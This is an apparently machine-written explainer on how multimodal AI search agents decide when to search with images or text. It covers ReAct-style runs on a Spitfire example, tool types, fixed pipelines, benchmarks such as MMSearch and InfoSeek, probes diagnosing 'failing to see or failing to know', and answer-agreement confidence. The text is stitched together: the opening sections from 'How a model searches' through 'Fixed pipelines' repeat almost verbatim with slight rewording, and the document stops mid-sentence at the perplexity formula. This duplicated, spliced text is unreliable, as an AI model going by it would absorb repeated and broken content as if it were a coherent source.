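# How multimodal AI models decide when and how to search with images and text

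## How a model searches with pictures and words

A multimodal model is a large AI model that takes pictures as well as text and answers in text. Most of its information comes from its training data, which stop at a certain date and cover famous things far better than obscure ones, so since about 2023 researchers have connected such models to search engines. A search agent is a model that alternates between reasoning and calling search tools until it gives an answer. Searching is harder when the question is about a picture, because the question usually leaves out the name of the thing pictured, which a search engine needs.

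Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a Spitfire, a British fighter plane from the Second World War, and asks, "Who designed this aircraft?" Searching for those words alone would not find the answer, R. J. Mitchell, because "this aircraft" could mean any aircraft. The model has to identify the plane first, then recall or look up who designed it.

*MMSearch-R1* (Wu, Deng et al., 2025) uses the same plane to separate these two requirements. Visual knowledge lets a model name the thing in the picture, and textual knowledge consists of facts about that thing. A model can have either without the other. If it has learned that Mitchell designed the Spitfire but doesn't recognise one photographed from below, a single search with the picture is enough. If it recognises the plane but lacks the designer's name, it needs only a search with words. A model that lacks both kinds of knowledge has to search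 with the picture first and then with words, because the text query needs the plane's name.

How specifically a model must identify the object in a picture depends on the question. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph of the Dominus Flevit Church. Recognizing that it is a church is enough to say which day people mostly go there, but saying who designed it requires knowing which church it is. Chen and colleagues found that, without a search engine, average adults could answer 70.8% of the questions in OK-VQA, an older test set, but only 4.4% of the questions in their own.

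### One run, turn by turn

Most search agents follow a pattern called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model writes down its reasoning and then one action, such as a tool call. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. For the Spitfire, a run could go like this:

1. The model notes a single-engined propeller fighter with rounded wings but cannot name the type with confidence. It calls a search with the photograph as the query. Five page titles come back with small pictures, and several contain the words "Supermarine Spitfire".
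2. The model compares the small pictures with the photograph and accepts the name. None of the titles mentions a designer, so it sends a text query: "Who designed the Supermarine Spitfire?" The results name R. J. Mitchell.
3. The model checks that the pages agree and gives the answer.

Geng, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *WebWatcher*, describe each round as think, act and observe. They write the trajectory, the full record of one run, as

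τ = {(t₀, o₀), (t₁, o₁), …, (t_L, o_L)}

where each t is an action and each o is what came back from it. A special "finish" action ends the run with an answer.

Wu and colleagues show a real run that follows this pattern. The picture shows a lunar rover, and the question is on which day of 2024 the project's cancellation became public. A model without search wrongly answered July 1. Their search agent first searched with the picture and got back titles mentioning NASA's VIPER rover, including one from a newspaper article on its cancellation. It then searched for the cancellation date in words, found NASA's announcement, and answered July 17. In another run, the picture shows a battle and the question is which one. Searching with the picture was enough, because two of the titles named the Battle of Flodden. The other titles they show came from a stock-photo page and a forum question about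 medieval armies, so even a successful search can return many irrelevant results.

The rules for ending a run differ widely between systems. Wu and colleagues allow three turns with at most two searches, and allow image search only in the first turn, so an agent that needs both kinds of search cannot retry a failed text query. *MMSearch-Plus* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2025) allows most models up to 20 rounds of searching. The agent in *MTA-Agent* (2026) stops early when the model signals completion with a confidence above 0.7, or after two failed tool calls in a row.

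### What each tool takes and returns

Five tools recur across these systems. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *VisBrowse-Bench*, give their agent all five:

| Tool | Takes | Returns | For the Spitfire question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse image search | A picture | Similar pictures, with the titles and addresses of their pages | Finds pages with "Spitfire" in the title |
| Text search | Words | A ranked list of pages, with titles, addresses and short excerpts | Finds pages about the designer |
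| Text-to-image search | Words | Pictures, with titles and page addresses | Fetches known Spitfire photographs for comparison |
| Page visit | A page address and what to look for | A short conclusion drawn from the page | Reads the plane's design history |
| Cropping | A picture | One region of it as a new picture | Cuts one plane out of a crowded airfield |

Reverse image search returns pages with similar-looking pictures, and the model has to work out the name of what is pictured from the pages' titles. Some services return more information. *AVIS* (Hu, Iscen and colleagues, 2023) used Google Lens, which can also supply product titles, captions of similar pictures and matching entries from a database of known things.

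The query can be the whole photograph (whole-image search) or one region of it (cropped search). In *ModalSearcher* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the search tool takes a picture and a region together and does the cropping itself. Tao and colleagues instead show the model numbered boxes that people have already checked, and the model picks one to enlarge or search with.

The two systems differ more in text search. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a search returns only a list of pages, and the agent must make further calls to read them. In Wu and colleagues' system, one call fetches up to five pages, extracts clean text and passes each page to a second model, which summarises it with respect to the user's question. One search in Wu and colleagues' system does what takes about six calls in Zhang and colleagues', so the number of calls is of little use for comparing papers.

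Text-to-image search matters when the evidence is visual, for instance when an agent must find a picture of an event and see who is in it. Search tools also differ in what they show the agent. The tool in *MTA-Agent* returns written descriptions of the pictures it finds, which are of little use for tasks such as comparing wing shapes.

The term "image search" can be misleading because papers use it for different tools, such as one that takes words (Zhang and colleagues) and one that takes the user's picture (Wu and colleagues). Yin and colleagues mistakenly describe MMSearch-R1's image tool as text-to-image search, though it submits the picture. Here "image search" means reverse image search unless stated otherwise.

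### Fixed pipelines and on-demand search

The simplest way to give a model search results is a fixed pipeline, a system that runs the same searches in the same order for every question. Given the Spitfire photograph, it would run an image search, have the model write a text query from the results, fetch pages and prompt the model for an answer. It would run every step even if the model could name Mitchell without searching.

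Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MMSearch*, built an influential one. For a question with a picture, the pipeline first runs Google Lens and gives the model a screenshot of the results. The model then goes through three steps:

- It rewrites the user's question as a query for an ordinary search engine ("requery").
- It picks the most promising website from the results, judging by title, excerpt and a screenshot of the top of the page ("rerank").
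- It answers from the relevant text of that website and a screenshot of the full page ("summarisation").

It made sense to start with fixed pipelines, which need no training and work with any multimodal model. Because the steps never change, Jiang and colleagues could also score each one separately and see where a model went wrong. Pipelines can also make a model much more accurate. When Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o run one image search and then one text search on every question, its average accuracy over five test sets rose from 36.0% to 62.1%.

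A fixed sequence of searches is wasteful and rigid because it runs every search for every question, whether or not the question needs it. Hu and colleagues add that nobody can predict before running an image search what it will return or whether it will help, so a plan made in advance will often be wrong. They tested this by giving fixed sequences and their own agent the same tools. On InfoSeek questions about things absent from the training questions, the best fixed sequence reached 36.1% and the agent 50.7%. I would not attribute the whole gap to better tool choice, though.

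## How a model searches with pictures and words

A multimodal model is a large AI model that takes pictures as well as text and answers in text. Most of what it knows comes from its training data, which stop at a certain date and cover famous things far better than obscure ones, so since about 2023 researchers have connected such models to search engines. A model that alternates between reasoning and calling search tools until it gives an answer is called a search agent. Answering a question about a picture is harder for it than ordinary web search, because the question usually leaves out the name of the thing it asks about, and a search engine needs that name.

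Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a Spitfire, the British fighter plane of the Second World War, and asks, "Who designed this aircraft?" Searching for those words alone would not find the answer, R. J. Mitchell, because "this aircraft" could mean any aircraft. The model has to identify the plane first, then recall or look up who designed it.

*MMSearch-R1* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same plane to separate these two requirements. A model needs visual knowledge to name the thing in the picture, and textual knowledge to give facts about it once it has a name. A model may have learned that Mitchell designed the Spitfire but not recognise one photographed from below, in which case it only needs to search with the picture. Or it may recognise the plane but not know the designer, and then it only needs to search with words. A model that lacks both kinds of knowledge has to search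 with the picture first and then with words, because the text query needs the plane's name.

How exact the name must be depends on the question. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?*, show a photograph of the Dominus Flevit Church. Recognizing that it is a church is enough to say which day people mostly go there, but saying who designed it requires knowing which church it is. They report that, without a search engine, average adults can answer 70.8% of the questions in OK-VQA, an older test set, but only 4.4% of those in the paper's test set.

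### One run, turn by turn

Most search agents follow the ReAct pattern, short for "reasoning and acting". The model writes down its reasoning and then one action, such as a tool call. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. For the Spitfire, a run could go like this:

1. The model notes a single-engined propeller fighter with rounded wings but cannot name the type with confidence. It calls a search with the photograph as the query. Five page titles come back with small pictures, and several contain the words "Supermarine Spitfire".
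2. The model compares the small pictures with the photograph and accepts the name. None of the titles mentions a designer, so it sends a text query: "Who designed the Supermarine Spitfire?" The results name R. J. Mitchell.
3. The model checks that the pages agree and gives the answer.

Geng, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *WebWatcher*, describe each round as think, act and observe. They write the trajectory, the full record of one run, as

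τ = {(t₀, o₀), (t₁, o₁), …, (t_L, o_L)}

where each t is an action and each o is what came back from it. A special "finish" action ends the run with an answer.

Wu and colleagues give a real example of this pattern. The picture shows a lunar rover, and the question is on which day in 2024 the project's cancellation became public. A model without search wrongly answered July 1. Their search agent first searched with the picture and found titles mentioning NASA's VIPER rover, including one from a newspaper article on its cancellation. It then searched for the cancellation date in words, found NASA's own announcement, and answered July 17. In another example, the picture shows a battle and the question is which one. Searching with the picture was enough, because two of the titles it returned named the Battle of Flodden. The other titles shown came from a stock-photo page and a forum question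 about medieval armies, so even a successful search can return many unhelpful results.

The rules for ending a run differ a lot between systems. Wu and colleagues allow three turns with at most two searches, and they allow image search only in the first turn. An agent that needs both kinds of search has no searches left if its text query fails. *MMSearch-Plus* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2025) allows most models up to 20 rounds of searching. The agent in *MTA-Agent* (2026) stops early when the model reports with a confidence above 0.7 that it is done, or after two failed tool calls in a row.

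### What each tool takes and returns

Five tools recur across these systems. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *VisBrowse-Bench*, give their agent all five:

| Tool | Takes | Returns | For the Spitfire question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse image search | A picture | Similar pictures, with the titles and addresses of their pages | Finds pages with "Spitfire" in the title |
| Text search | Words | A ranked list of pages, with titles, addresses and short excerpts | Finds pages about the designer |
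| Text-to-image search | Words | Pictures, with titles and page addresses | Fetches known Spitfire photographs for comparison |
| Page visit | A page address and what to look for | A short conclusion drawn from the page | Reads the plane's design history |
| Cropping | A picture | One region of it as a new picture | Cuts one plane out of a crowded airfield |

Reverse image search returns pages with similar-looking pictures, and the model has to work out the object's name from the page titles. Some services provide more information. *AVIS* (Hu, Iscen and colleagues, 2023) used Google Lens, which can also supply product titles, captions of similar pictures and matching entries from a database of known things.

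A model can search with the whole photograph (whole-image search) or with one region of it (cropped search). *ModalSearcher* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the crop into the search tool, which takes both a picture and a region as input. Tao and colleagues instead show the model numbered boxes that people have already checked, and the model picks one to enlarge or search with.

The systems differ more in how they search text. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a text search returns only a list of results, and the agent must make further calls to read the pages. In Wu and colleagues' system, one call fetches up to five pages, extracts their text and passes each to a second model, which summarises it in light of the user's question. That one call is equivalent to about six in the other system, so the number of calls is a poor way to compare systems across papers.

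Text-to-image search matters when the evidence is visual, for instance when an agent must find a picture of an event and see who is in it. Search tools also differ in what they return to the agent. The tool in *MTA-Agent* returns text descriptions of the pictures, which are of little use for comparing visual details such as the shape of a wing.

The names of these tools can be misleading. "Image search" means searching with words in the paper by Zhang and colleagues, but searching with the user's picture in the one by Wu and colleagues. Yin and colleagues mistakenly describe the image tool of MMSearch-R1 as text-to-image search, though it submits the picture. Here "image search" on its own means reverse image search.

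### Fixed pipelines and on-demand search

The simplest way to give a model search results is a fixed pipeline, which runs the same searches in the same order for every question. It would run an image search on the Spitfire photograph, have the model write a text query from the results, fetch pages and prompt the model for an answer. It would run all these steps even if the model could name Mitchell without searching.

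Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MMSearch*, built an early one. For a question with a picture, the pipeline first runs Google Lens and gives the model a screenshot of the results. The model then goes through three steps:

- It rewrites the user's question as a query for an ordinary search engine ("requery").
- It picks the most promising website from the results, judging by title, excerpt and a screenshot of the top of the page ("rerank").
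- It answers from the relevant text of that website and a screenshot of the full page ("summarisation").

A fixed pipeline was a good place to start because it needs no training and works with any multimodal model. Since the steps never change, Jiang and colleagues could also score each one separately and see where a model went wrong. A pipeline can also improve accuracy substantially. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, run one image search and then one text search on every question, its average accuracy over five test sets rose from 36.0% to 62.1%.

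A fixed sequence is wasteful and rigid because it runs every search for every question, whether or not the question needs one. Hu and colleagues add that a planner cannot predict what an image search will return, or whether it will help, before running it, so a plan made in advance often fails. They tested this by giving a fixed sequence and their own agent the same tools. On InfoSeek test questions about things absent from the dataset's training data, the best fixed sequence scored 36.1% and the agent 50.7%. Better tool choice may not explain the whole gap, since the agent could also discard a useless result and try something else.

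Fixed pipelines differ widely in strength depending on who built them, so a claim that an agent "beats the fixed pipeline" means little without knowing which pipeline was used. On the MMSearch questions, GPT-4o gained about 5 points from the pipeline of Geng and colleagues (18.7% to 24.1%) and about 40 from that of Wu and colleagues (22.2% to 62.5%). On SimpleVQA, the smaller model Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 30.7% to 21.0% with the Geng pipeline and rose from 38.4% to 51.6% with the Wu pipeline. The two teams may not have used identical questions, but that could hardly explain differences this large.

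The alternative is on-demand search, in which the model searches only when it judges it necessary. For the Spitfire question, it might search twice, once or not at all. On-demand search reduces the number of calls and irrelevant pages, but it works only if the model can identify its knowledge boundary, the line between questions it can answer unaided and those it cannot. A model that confidently mistakes the Spitfire for a Hurricane will skip the search that would have corrected it.

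### From AVIS to trained search agents

AVIS, a 2023 system by Hu and colleagues, already chose its tools step by step without being trained to do so. The team recorded how ten people used the same tools to answer 644 questions about pictures. They used these records to draw up a graph of which tools may follow which, and put examples of the human choices into the prompt of an ordinary language model. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues introduced a benchmark specifically for searching with pictures.

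In 2025, researchers began training models to search in earnest. Wu and colleagues argued that a model working from instructions alone never learns from its searches, so they built MMSearch-R1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. Geng and colleagues first trained WebWatcher to imitate 8,000 recorded runs, then used reinforcement learning. WebWatcher could also visit pages and run code.

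The tools changed along with the training. According to *Visual-Seeker* (2026), early agents searched with the whole picture, and later ones learned to crop it so that the background would not interfere. The review of earlier work in *Selection-Based Structured Reasoning* (2026) lists 2026 systems that run much longer searches, and one that trains in a static copy of the search environment before using the live web.

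Yin and colleagues, writing in November 2026, find that many agents still use the picture at the start and then do everything else in words, as the earlier pipelines did. Their ModalSearcher chooses at every turn between text search, text-to-image search, image search and reading a page. Its 8-billion-parameter version averages 57.0% on five test sets, 16.2 points more than Qwen3-VL-8B with the same tools and workflow but without further training.

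### The test sets and who grades them

Seven test sets come up again and again in this research:

- InfoSeek, from Chen and colleagues, asks for facts about a pictured building, animal, dish or the like. It has about 1.35 million questions generated from a database and 8,900 written by people.
- SimpleVQA, which Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVQA*, introduced, has 2,025 short factual questions, 1,013 of them in English, with companion questions that check whether the model can name the thing at all.
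- LiveVQA, from Fu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge*, draws on recent news, videos and scientific papers. Its test split has 3,000 questions, but Wu and colleagues used an earlier version with 3,602 questions from news alone.
- FVQA-test, from Wu and colleagues, has 1,800 questions that people wrote or checked, a third of them taken from InfoSeek. It is unrelated to the 2017 dataset FVQA.
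- MMSearch, from Jiang and colleagues, has 300 questions on rare facts and on news from May to August 2024. Only 171 come with a picture.
- MMSearch-Plus, from Tao and colleagues, has 311 questions that turn on small visual clues, such as tiny print or a detail of a uniform.
- BrowseComp-VL, from Geng and colleagues, has 199 questions that take several steps of research and 200 harder ones that also blur names, dates and quantities.

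A more recent one, VDR-Bench, aims to keep a whole-image search from giving the answer away.

These question sets go out of date. Models had to search for 2024 news when Jiang and colleagues collected it, but newer models may be able to answer questions about it without searching. Tao and colleagues saw this happen to some of their questions as new models came out, and they promise to keep replacing such questions.

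A model usually grades the answers. Wu and colleagues give GPT-4o the picture, the question, the reference answer and the response, and ask for a yes or no. They use a model because an exact text match would reject "Reginald Joseph Mitchell" when the reference is "R. J. Mitchell", whereas GPT-4o is instructed to accept a more specific form of the right answer. Tao and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and found complete agreement, but their reference answers averaged under four words, and long answers would be a harder test.

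In the original MMSearch scoring, Jiang and colleagues gave 75% of the total to the answer's word overlap with the reference (an F1 score), 10% each to choosing the website and summarising it, and 5% to rewriting the query. Under the F1 score, "Reginald Joseph Mitchell" would earn a third of the marks for a correct answer. The 2024 scores are therefore not comparable with the accuracies that later papers report on the same questions.

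## What the model is missing: failing to see and failing to know

If a multimodal model names the wrong designer for a Spitfire in a photograph, we can't tell why from the answer alone. The model may not know what a Spitfire looks like or who designed it, or the photograph may be too blurred. It may also be able to name the designer, R. J. Mitchell, when the question mentions the Spitfire in words but not when it sees a picture, in which case it doesn't need to search.

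Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, built a procedure for telling whether a model failed to recognise what was in an image or lacked knowledge about it. They give two examples of similar wrong answers. Shown a palace in Shenyang and asked where it was, a model answered Beijing. When asked whether the building was Mukden Palace, it said no, it was the Forbidden City, so it had mistaken one palace for another. Shown a moth from Asia and Europe and asked where it was native to, the model answered the East Coast of North America. It said yes when asked whether the insect was a pale tussock moth, so it had recognised the moth but got its range wrong.

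### The decision tree

Vo and colleagues put each pair of picture and question through a series of tests, separately for each model:

1. They ask whether the thing in the picture is X, using the correct name, and then ask again with three wrong names from the same category. The model must say yes to the correct name and no to all three wrong ones. If it fails, they label the case "unknown entity".
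2. If it passes, they ask the original question. A correct answer is a "success".
3. If the answer is wrong, they ask again with the name in the question, for example "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?" The picture stays in view. If the model now answers correctly, the label is "unrecallable fact", meaning that it has the fact but did not retrieve it from the picture.
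4. If it is still wrong, the label is "unknown fact".

Open replies are hard to grade because a model may give an alias, a broader category or a description, so the first test uses yes/no questions. A model that always answers yes fails, and one that answers at random passes one time in sixteen.

The fifth outcome, "visual-evidence failure", covers pictures too poor to recognise anything from. Vo and colleagues made these pictures themselves, because both their datasets consist mostly of clear ones. They took pictures that a model had recognised and degraded them in up to four stages, each time adding blur, noise and compression and lowering the resolution. At each stage they repeated the yes/no question with the correct name, and they kept the first version that the model no longer recognised. They then cut the number of these pictures to match the number of unknown entities. The experiment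 therefore doesn't measure how often poor pictures cause errors in practice. It also leaves out common problems such as an odd angle, bad framing or a hangar hiding half the plane.

### How common each failure is

The questions came from PopVQA, which covers celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings chosen for their popularity, and from the iNaturalist part of the Encyclopedic VQA dataset, which covers plant and animal species. Vo and colleagues removed yes/no questions and questions offering a choice with "or". They also replaced each picture with a blank white one and dropped any question that at least one model could still answer. That left 4,863 questions on popular entities and 2,116 of the original 4,400 questions on species. Accuracy on the remaining questions is bound to be lower than on an ordinary test set, because the filter removes questions that a model can get right by guessing.

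They tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Leaving out the degraded pictures, the results ranged as follows:

| Outcome | Popular entities | Species |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Success | 34.9% at best | 20.8% at best |

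On both sets, every model lacked the fact more often than it failed to recognise what the image showed. Taken at face value, this means small models need text search considerably more often than image search.

However, a model can pass the recognition test with too rough an idea of what it sees, as Vo and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the wrong names at random within a broad group, such as insects, so a model can reject a grasshopper and a beetle without knowing which moth it is looking at. If they had tested the Spitfire this way, the wrong names might have been an airliner, a biplane and a heavy bomber, and a model that saw only "a small wartime fighter" would have passed. It might well have failed if one of the names had been the Hurricane, a similar fighter.

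Confirming a name is also easier than producing one. A search agent has to write "Supermarine Spitfire" into its text query without anyone suggesting it, so some models that pass the test would still need an image search. The strict rule sometimes errs in the other direction, because a model that could have named the thing fails if it accepts a single wrong name. On balance, I expect the table understates the need for image search, especially for species, where the exact name matters most.

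### Facts that a model recalls from a name but not from a picture

The idea of an unrecallable fact comes from Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. They built PopVQA, with 15,395 pictures of well-known people and things, to separate recognising something from knowing about it. They first asked each model to name the subject of each picture, and kept only the cases where it succeeded. They then asked the same factual question once with the name ("Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?") and once with a photograph ("Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?").

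All five models did worse with the photograph. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open model, fell from 45.3% to 27.6%, and a 34-billion-parameter model from the same family fell from 65.6% to 53.4%. Qwen2-VL fell the least, from 47.6% to 43.3%. These models had already named every person and thing correctly, so failure to recognise them cannot explain the gap.

Cohen and colleagues think the models have too few layers left to answer the question after identifying what is in the picture. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers. When the question contains a name, the model can start retrieving facts about it in the first few layers. When the question comes with a picture, the model must first work out who or what is in it, which leaves fewer layers for finding the fact. Consistent with this explanation, the models often mistakenly named the person in the picture when asked for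 that person's spouse, parent or child.

To find out when a model's choice of name is fixed, Cohen and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, on one picture and, partway through, replaced its internal representation of that picture with that of another. When they made the swap at layer 14 or earlier, the model always named the subject of the second picture, even when the first showed a basketball player and the second a company logo. It began to name the first picture's subject only when the swap came at around layer 20. Most of the information about the subject's identity therefore reached the answer in the second half of the layers.

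Another of their results counts against the simplest version of this explanation. In two of the models, they compared things the model could identify from its first few layers with things that took longer. The gap was slightly larger for the early group, at 18.2 points against 15.4 in one model and 18.3 against 17.0 in the other. If the simplest version were right, the gap would be smaller for this group, because early identification should leave more layers for recalling the fact. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity may be present early but not reach the words of the question until later.

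Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested 14 models and found that 11 answered questions less accurately from pictures than from names. Most of the models consist of a text-only language model with a picture-reading part added, so the researchers could compare each of these with the text-only model inside it. LLaVA-MORE-8B answered 23% of questions correctly from pictures, while its text-only model answered 41% from names. For GPT-4o, the figures were 73% and 77%. Two Gemma 3 models showed no gap, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did 4 points better from pictures. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that extensive training on pictures lets a model identify things early enough in its processing to use the same recall process as for names.

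They tested this on three LLaVA models, using questions that only the text-only model had answered correctly. When they copied the text-only model's early processing of the name into the picture model, the picture model got 35% of these questions right. When they copied it into random positions, the picture model got 16% right. The early layers matter, but most of the gap remains unexplained.

Reasoning in writing is a much simpler remedy. When Venhoff and colleagues told the models to reason step by step before answering, 13 of the 14 improved. Pixtral-Large rose from 56% to 71%, and GPT-4o reached 79%, the same as it scored with this instruction when given names instead of images. Only LLaVA-1.5-7B got worse, slipping from 19% to 18%. Once a model has written "this is a Spitfire", the name is in its input as text, and it can recall the designer as it would if the question had named the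 plane. A search agent that writes out its reasoning before each action should therefore be less prone to this problem than a model that answers at once.

This difficulty also arises with text questions that have the same two-step form as a question about a picture. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large language models on such questions, which required combining two facts from memory. With written reasoning switched off, the models succeeded only 37–64% of the time, although every fact involved was in their memory.

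These findings also suggest that Vo and colleagues' figure of 13–21% for unrecallable facts is too high. It includes Gemma-3-12B, for which Venhoff and colleagues found no gap. One reason is that Vo and colleagues count every question a model gets right only when given the name, but do not subtract those it gets right only when shown the picture. Cohen and colleagues found Qwen2-VL 16.8 points more accurate on paintings when it saw the picture, apparently because it could make better guesses, and they mention an athlete whose French team uniform revealed the language he speaks. A model may also get a reworded question right by luck on the second try. And some models that passed the lenient yes/no test may not have recognised the thing until the question named it.

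### Predicting the failure before the model answers

An agent cannot run these tests on a user's question, because they require the correct name and the correct answer. Vo and colleagues therefore looked for signs of each failure inside the model. They trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal numbers after it has processed the picture and question but before it writes anything. Each probe makes one decision in the tree.

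They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100. Precision is the share of flagged cases that the probe flags correctly, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. A perfect probe scores 100, and random guessing scores roughly the percentage of true cases in the data. A score therefore means little without its random baseline. These are the averages over the four models for the best probe in each case:

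| What the probe tells apart | Where it reads | Score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised or unrecognised | End of the picture | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Poor picture or unknown entity | End of the picture | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answer, once recognised | Last eight pieces of the prompt | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact | Last eight pieces of the prompt | 53.5 | 49.8 |

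The score of 97.0 is limited evidence that a probe can detect what the model recognises. All the poor pictures had been blurred and compressed in the same way, and the pictures of unknown entities had not, so a probe could separate the two groups just by detecting the blur.

The result for right and wrong answers is more useful because a system could use this probe to decide whether to get help before spending time on a wrong answer. The probe beat the best method that waits for the model to finish its answer, and that method scored 56.2. However, the probe needs access to the model's internals, while many other confidence measures need only its output.

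The last probe barely beats its baseline, and Vo and colleagues call the signal weak. However, the baselines for two of the probes appear to be swapped. Vo and colleagues made the groups of poor pictures and unknown entities equal in size, so random guessing between them should score about 50, but they report 31.4. Unknown facts are far more common than unrecallable ones, so random guessing there should score nearer 30 than the 49.8 they report. Four of the six types of probe also scored below this reported baseline, which is hard to explain unless the two were swapped. If they were, the signal is stronger than Vo and colleagues conclude, though a score of 53.5 is still too low to rely on.

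When a system can't tell whether the model learned a fact but failed to recall it or never learned it, searching is safer. If the model did learn the fact, the system runs a text search it didn't need. If the model never learned it and the system only prompts it to try again without new information, the answer will probably stay wrong.

The probes also lose accuracy on subjects they weren't trained on. When Vo and colleagues trained them on popular entities and tested them on species, the score for recognition fell to 74.7 and the score for telling right answers from wrong ones fell to 51.9. A developer would probably have to retrain them for each new kind of question.

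### Matching the remedy to the failure

Vo and colleagues then used the probes to choose a remedy for each question. If they predicted success, the model's original answer stood. Otherwise GPT-5, a much stronger model from OpenAI, supplied one of four kinds of help, and the original model answered again:

- For a poor picture, GPT-5 generated a clearer version.
- For an unknown entity, it named the thing and described it in a sentence or two.
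- For an unrecallable fact, it rewrote the question to include the name that the original model had given, without adding any facts.
- For an unknown fact, it supplied one to three short facts about the thing that the original model had named.

Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 points, depending on the model and the dataset. On species questions, Qwen2.5-VL went from 4.8% to 39.6% and Qwen3-VL from 6.3% to 45.6%. On popular entities, Gemma went from 31.0% to 63.9%. In most cases, help with unknown facts accounted for the largest part of the gain. Even with help, every model got more than half of the species questions wrong.

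It is unclear how much of this comes from choosing the right remedy. GPT-5 knows far more than the four small models, and the facts it supplied could include the answer itself. Vo and colleagues did not report how the models perform when GPT-5 gives the same help on every question. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that a strong helper is useful, but it doesn't show whether the diagnosis adds to that benefit.

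Errors can also carry over from one step to the next. When GPT-5 supplied facts, it received only the name that the small model gave, not the picture. If the small model called the Spitfire a Hurricane, GPT-5 would supply facts about the Hurricane, such as its designer, Sydney Camm. A text search has the same weakness because it returns pages about whatever name is in the query.

### Which search the Spitfire question needs

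GPT-5 played the part that search tools play for an agent. Naming the thing corresponds to an image search, and supplying facts about it corresponds to a text search. For the Spitfire, the five outcomes translate as follows:

| Outcome | What happens | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Visual-evidence failure | The plane is a blurred speck | Enlarge or repair the picture, or ask for a better one, then try an image search if it is still unsure |
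| Unknown entity | The picture is clear, but the model cannot name the plane | Image search |
| Unknown fact | The model recognises a Spitfire but does not know its designer | Text search |
| Unrecallable fact | The model recognises a Spitfire and knows about Mitchell, but answers wrongly from the picture | No search: write down the plane's name, then answer |
| Success | The model answers "R. J. Mitchell" | No search |

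Vo and colleagues stop testing as soon as a model fails to recognise something, so their tree doesn't show whether the model also lacks the fact and would need a text search after the image search. An agent should therefore check again what it knows once the image search has given it a name. Training rewards can also treat uncertainty about the picture separately from uncertainty about the facts.

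Gemma answered 34.9% of the questions on popular entities unaided, and at least another 14.4% needed only the entity's name. An ideal agent could therefore skip searching on roughly half of the questions, but Gemma would skip fewer because it cannot reliably tell which ones don't need a search.

### Misreading a clear picture

A model can also know what is in a picture and still misread it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy, some with pictures and some without. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Neither requires the name of anything obscure or a fact from outside the picture.

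Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Across all the models, mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so this breakdown of errors is weak evidence of how often models misread ordinary photographs.

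Search does little to fix errors like these, because no web page records how many mugs are steaming in a user's photograph. A misreading can also misdirect a search. If a user asks about a particular Spitfire and the agent misreads a digit of the serial number on its fuselage, a text search may return the history of a different plane. The agent would do better to crop the picture and reread the number before searching.

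## Estimating whether the answer is already known

A developer who cannot use probes can still estimate from a model's output whether the model can answer a question correctly without searching. The developer can check whether repeated answers agree, how much probability the model assigned to the words it generated, and how much confidence the answer expresses.

*Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (Ding, Ni and Bi, 2025) tested all three on multimodal models. None requires training the model, but the first two need some questions with known answers to set a cut-off.

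### Agreement among repeated answers

Ding and colleagues first have the model answer the question with randomness switched off, and treat this as its main answer. They then have it answer ten more times with randomness on. A small language model counts how many of the ten answers mean the same as the main answer, and the score is that count divided by ten.

Suppose the main answer to the Spitfire question is "R. J. Mitchell" and the ten further answers are these:

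| Sampled answer | Times | Matches the main answer? |
|---|---|---|
| R. J. Mitchell | 4 | Yes |
| Reginald Mitchell | 2 | Yes |
| Sydney Camm | 3 | No |
| Roy Chadwick | 1 | No |

The agreement is 6/10, or 0.6. The agent searches if the agreement is below a threshold and otherwise gives its main answer. With a threshold of 0.7 it would search, and with 0.5 it would answer "R. J. Mitchell" without searching.

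To choose the threshold, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers and picks the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Raising the threshold lets fewer wrong answers through but causes more needless searches. A threshold that works for one kind of question may not work for another.

Agreement measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. If the model mistook the Spitfire for a Hurricane, it might answer "Sydney Camm" nine times out of ten. The agreement would then be 0.9, and the agent would skip the search it needed.

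### Probabilities and stated confidence

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and assigns each one a probability. Ding and colleagues combine these into a measure called perplexity:

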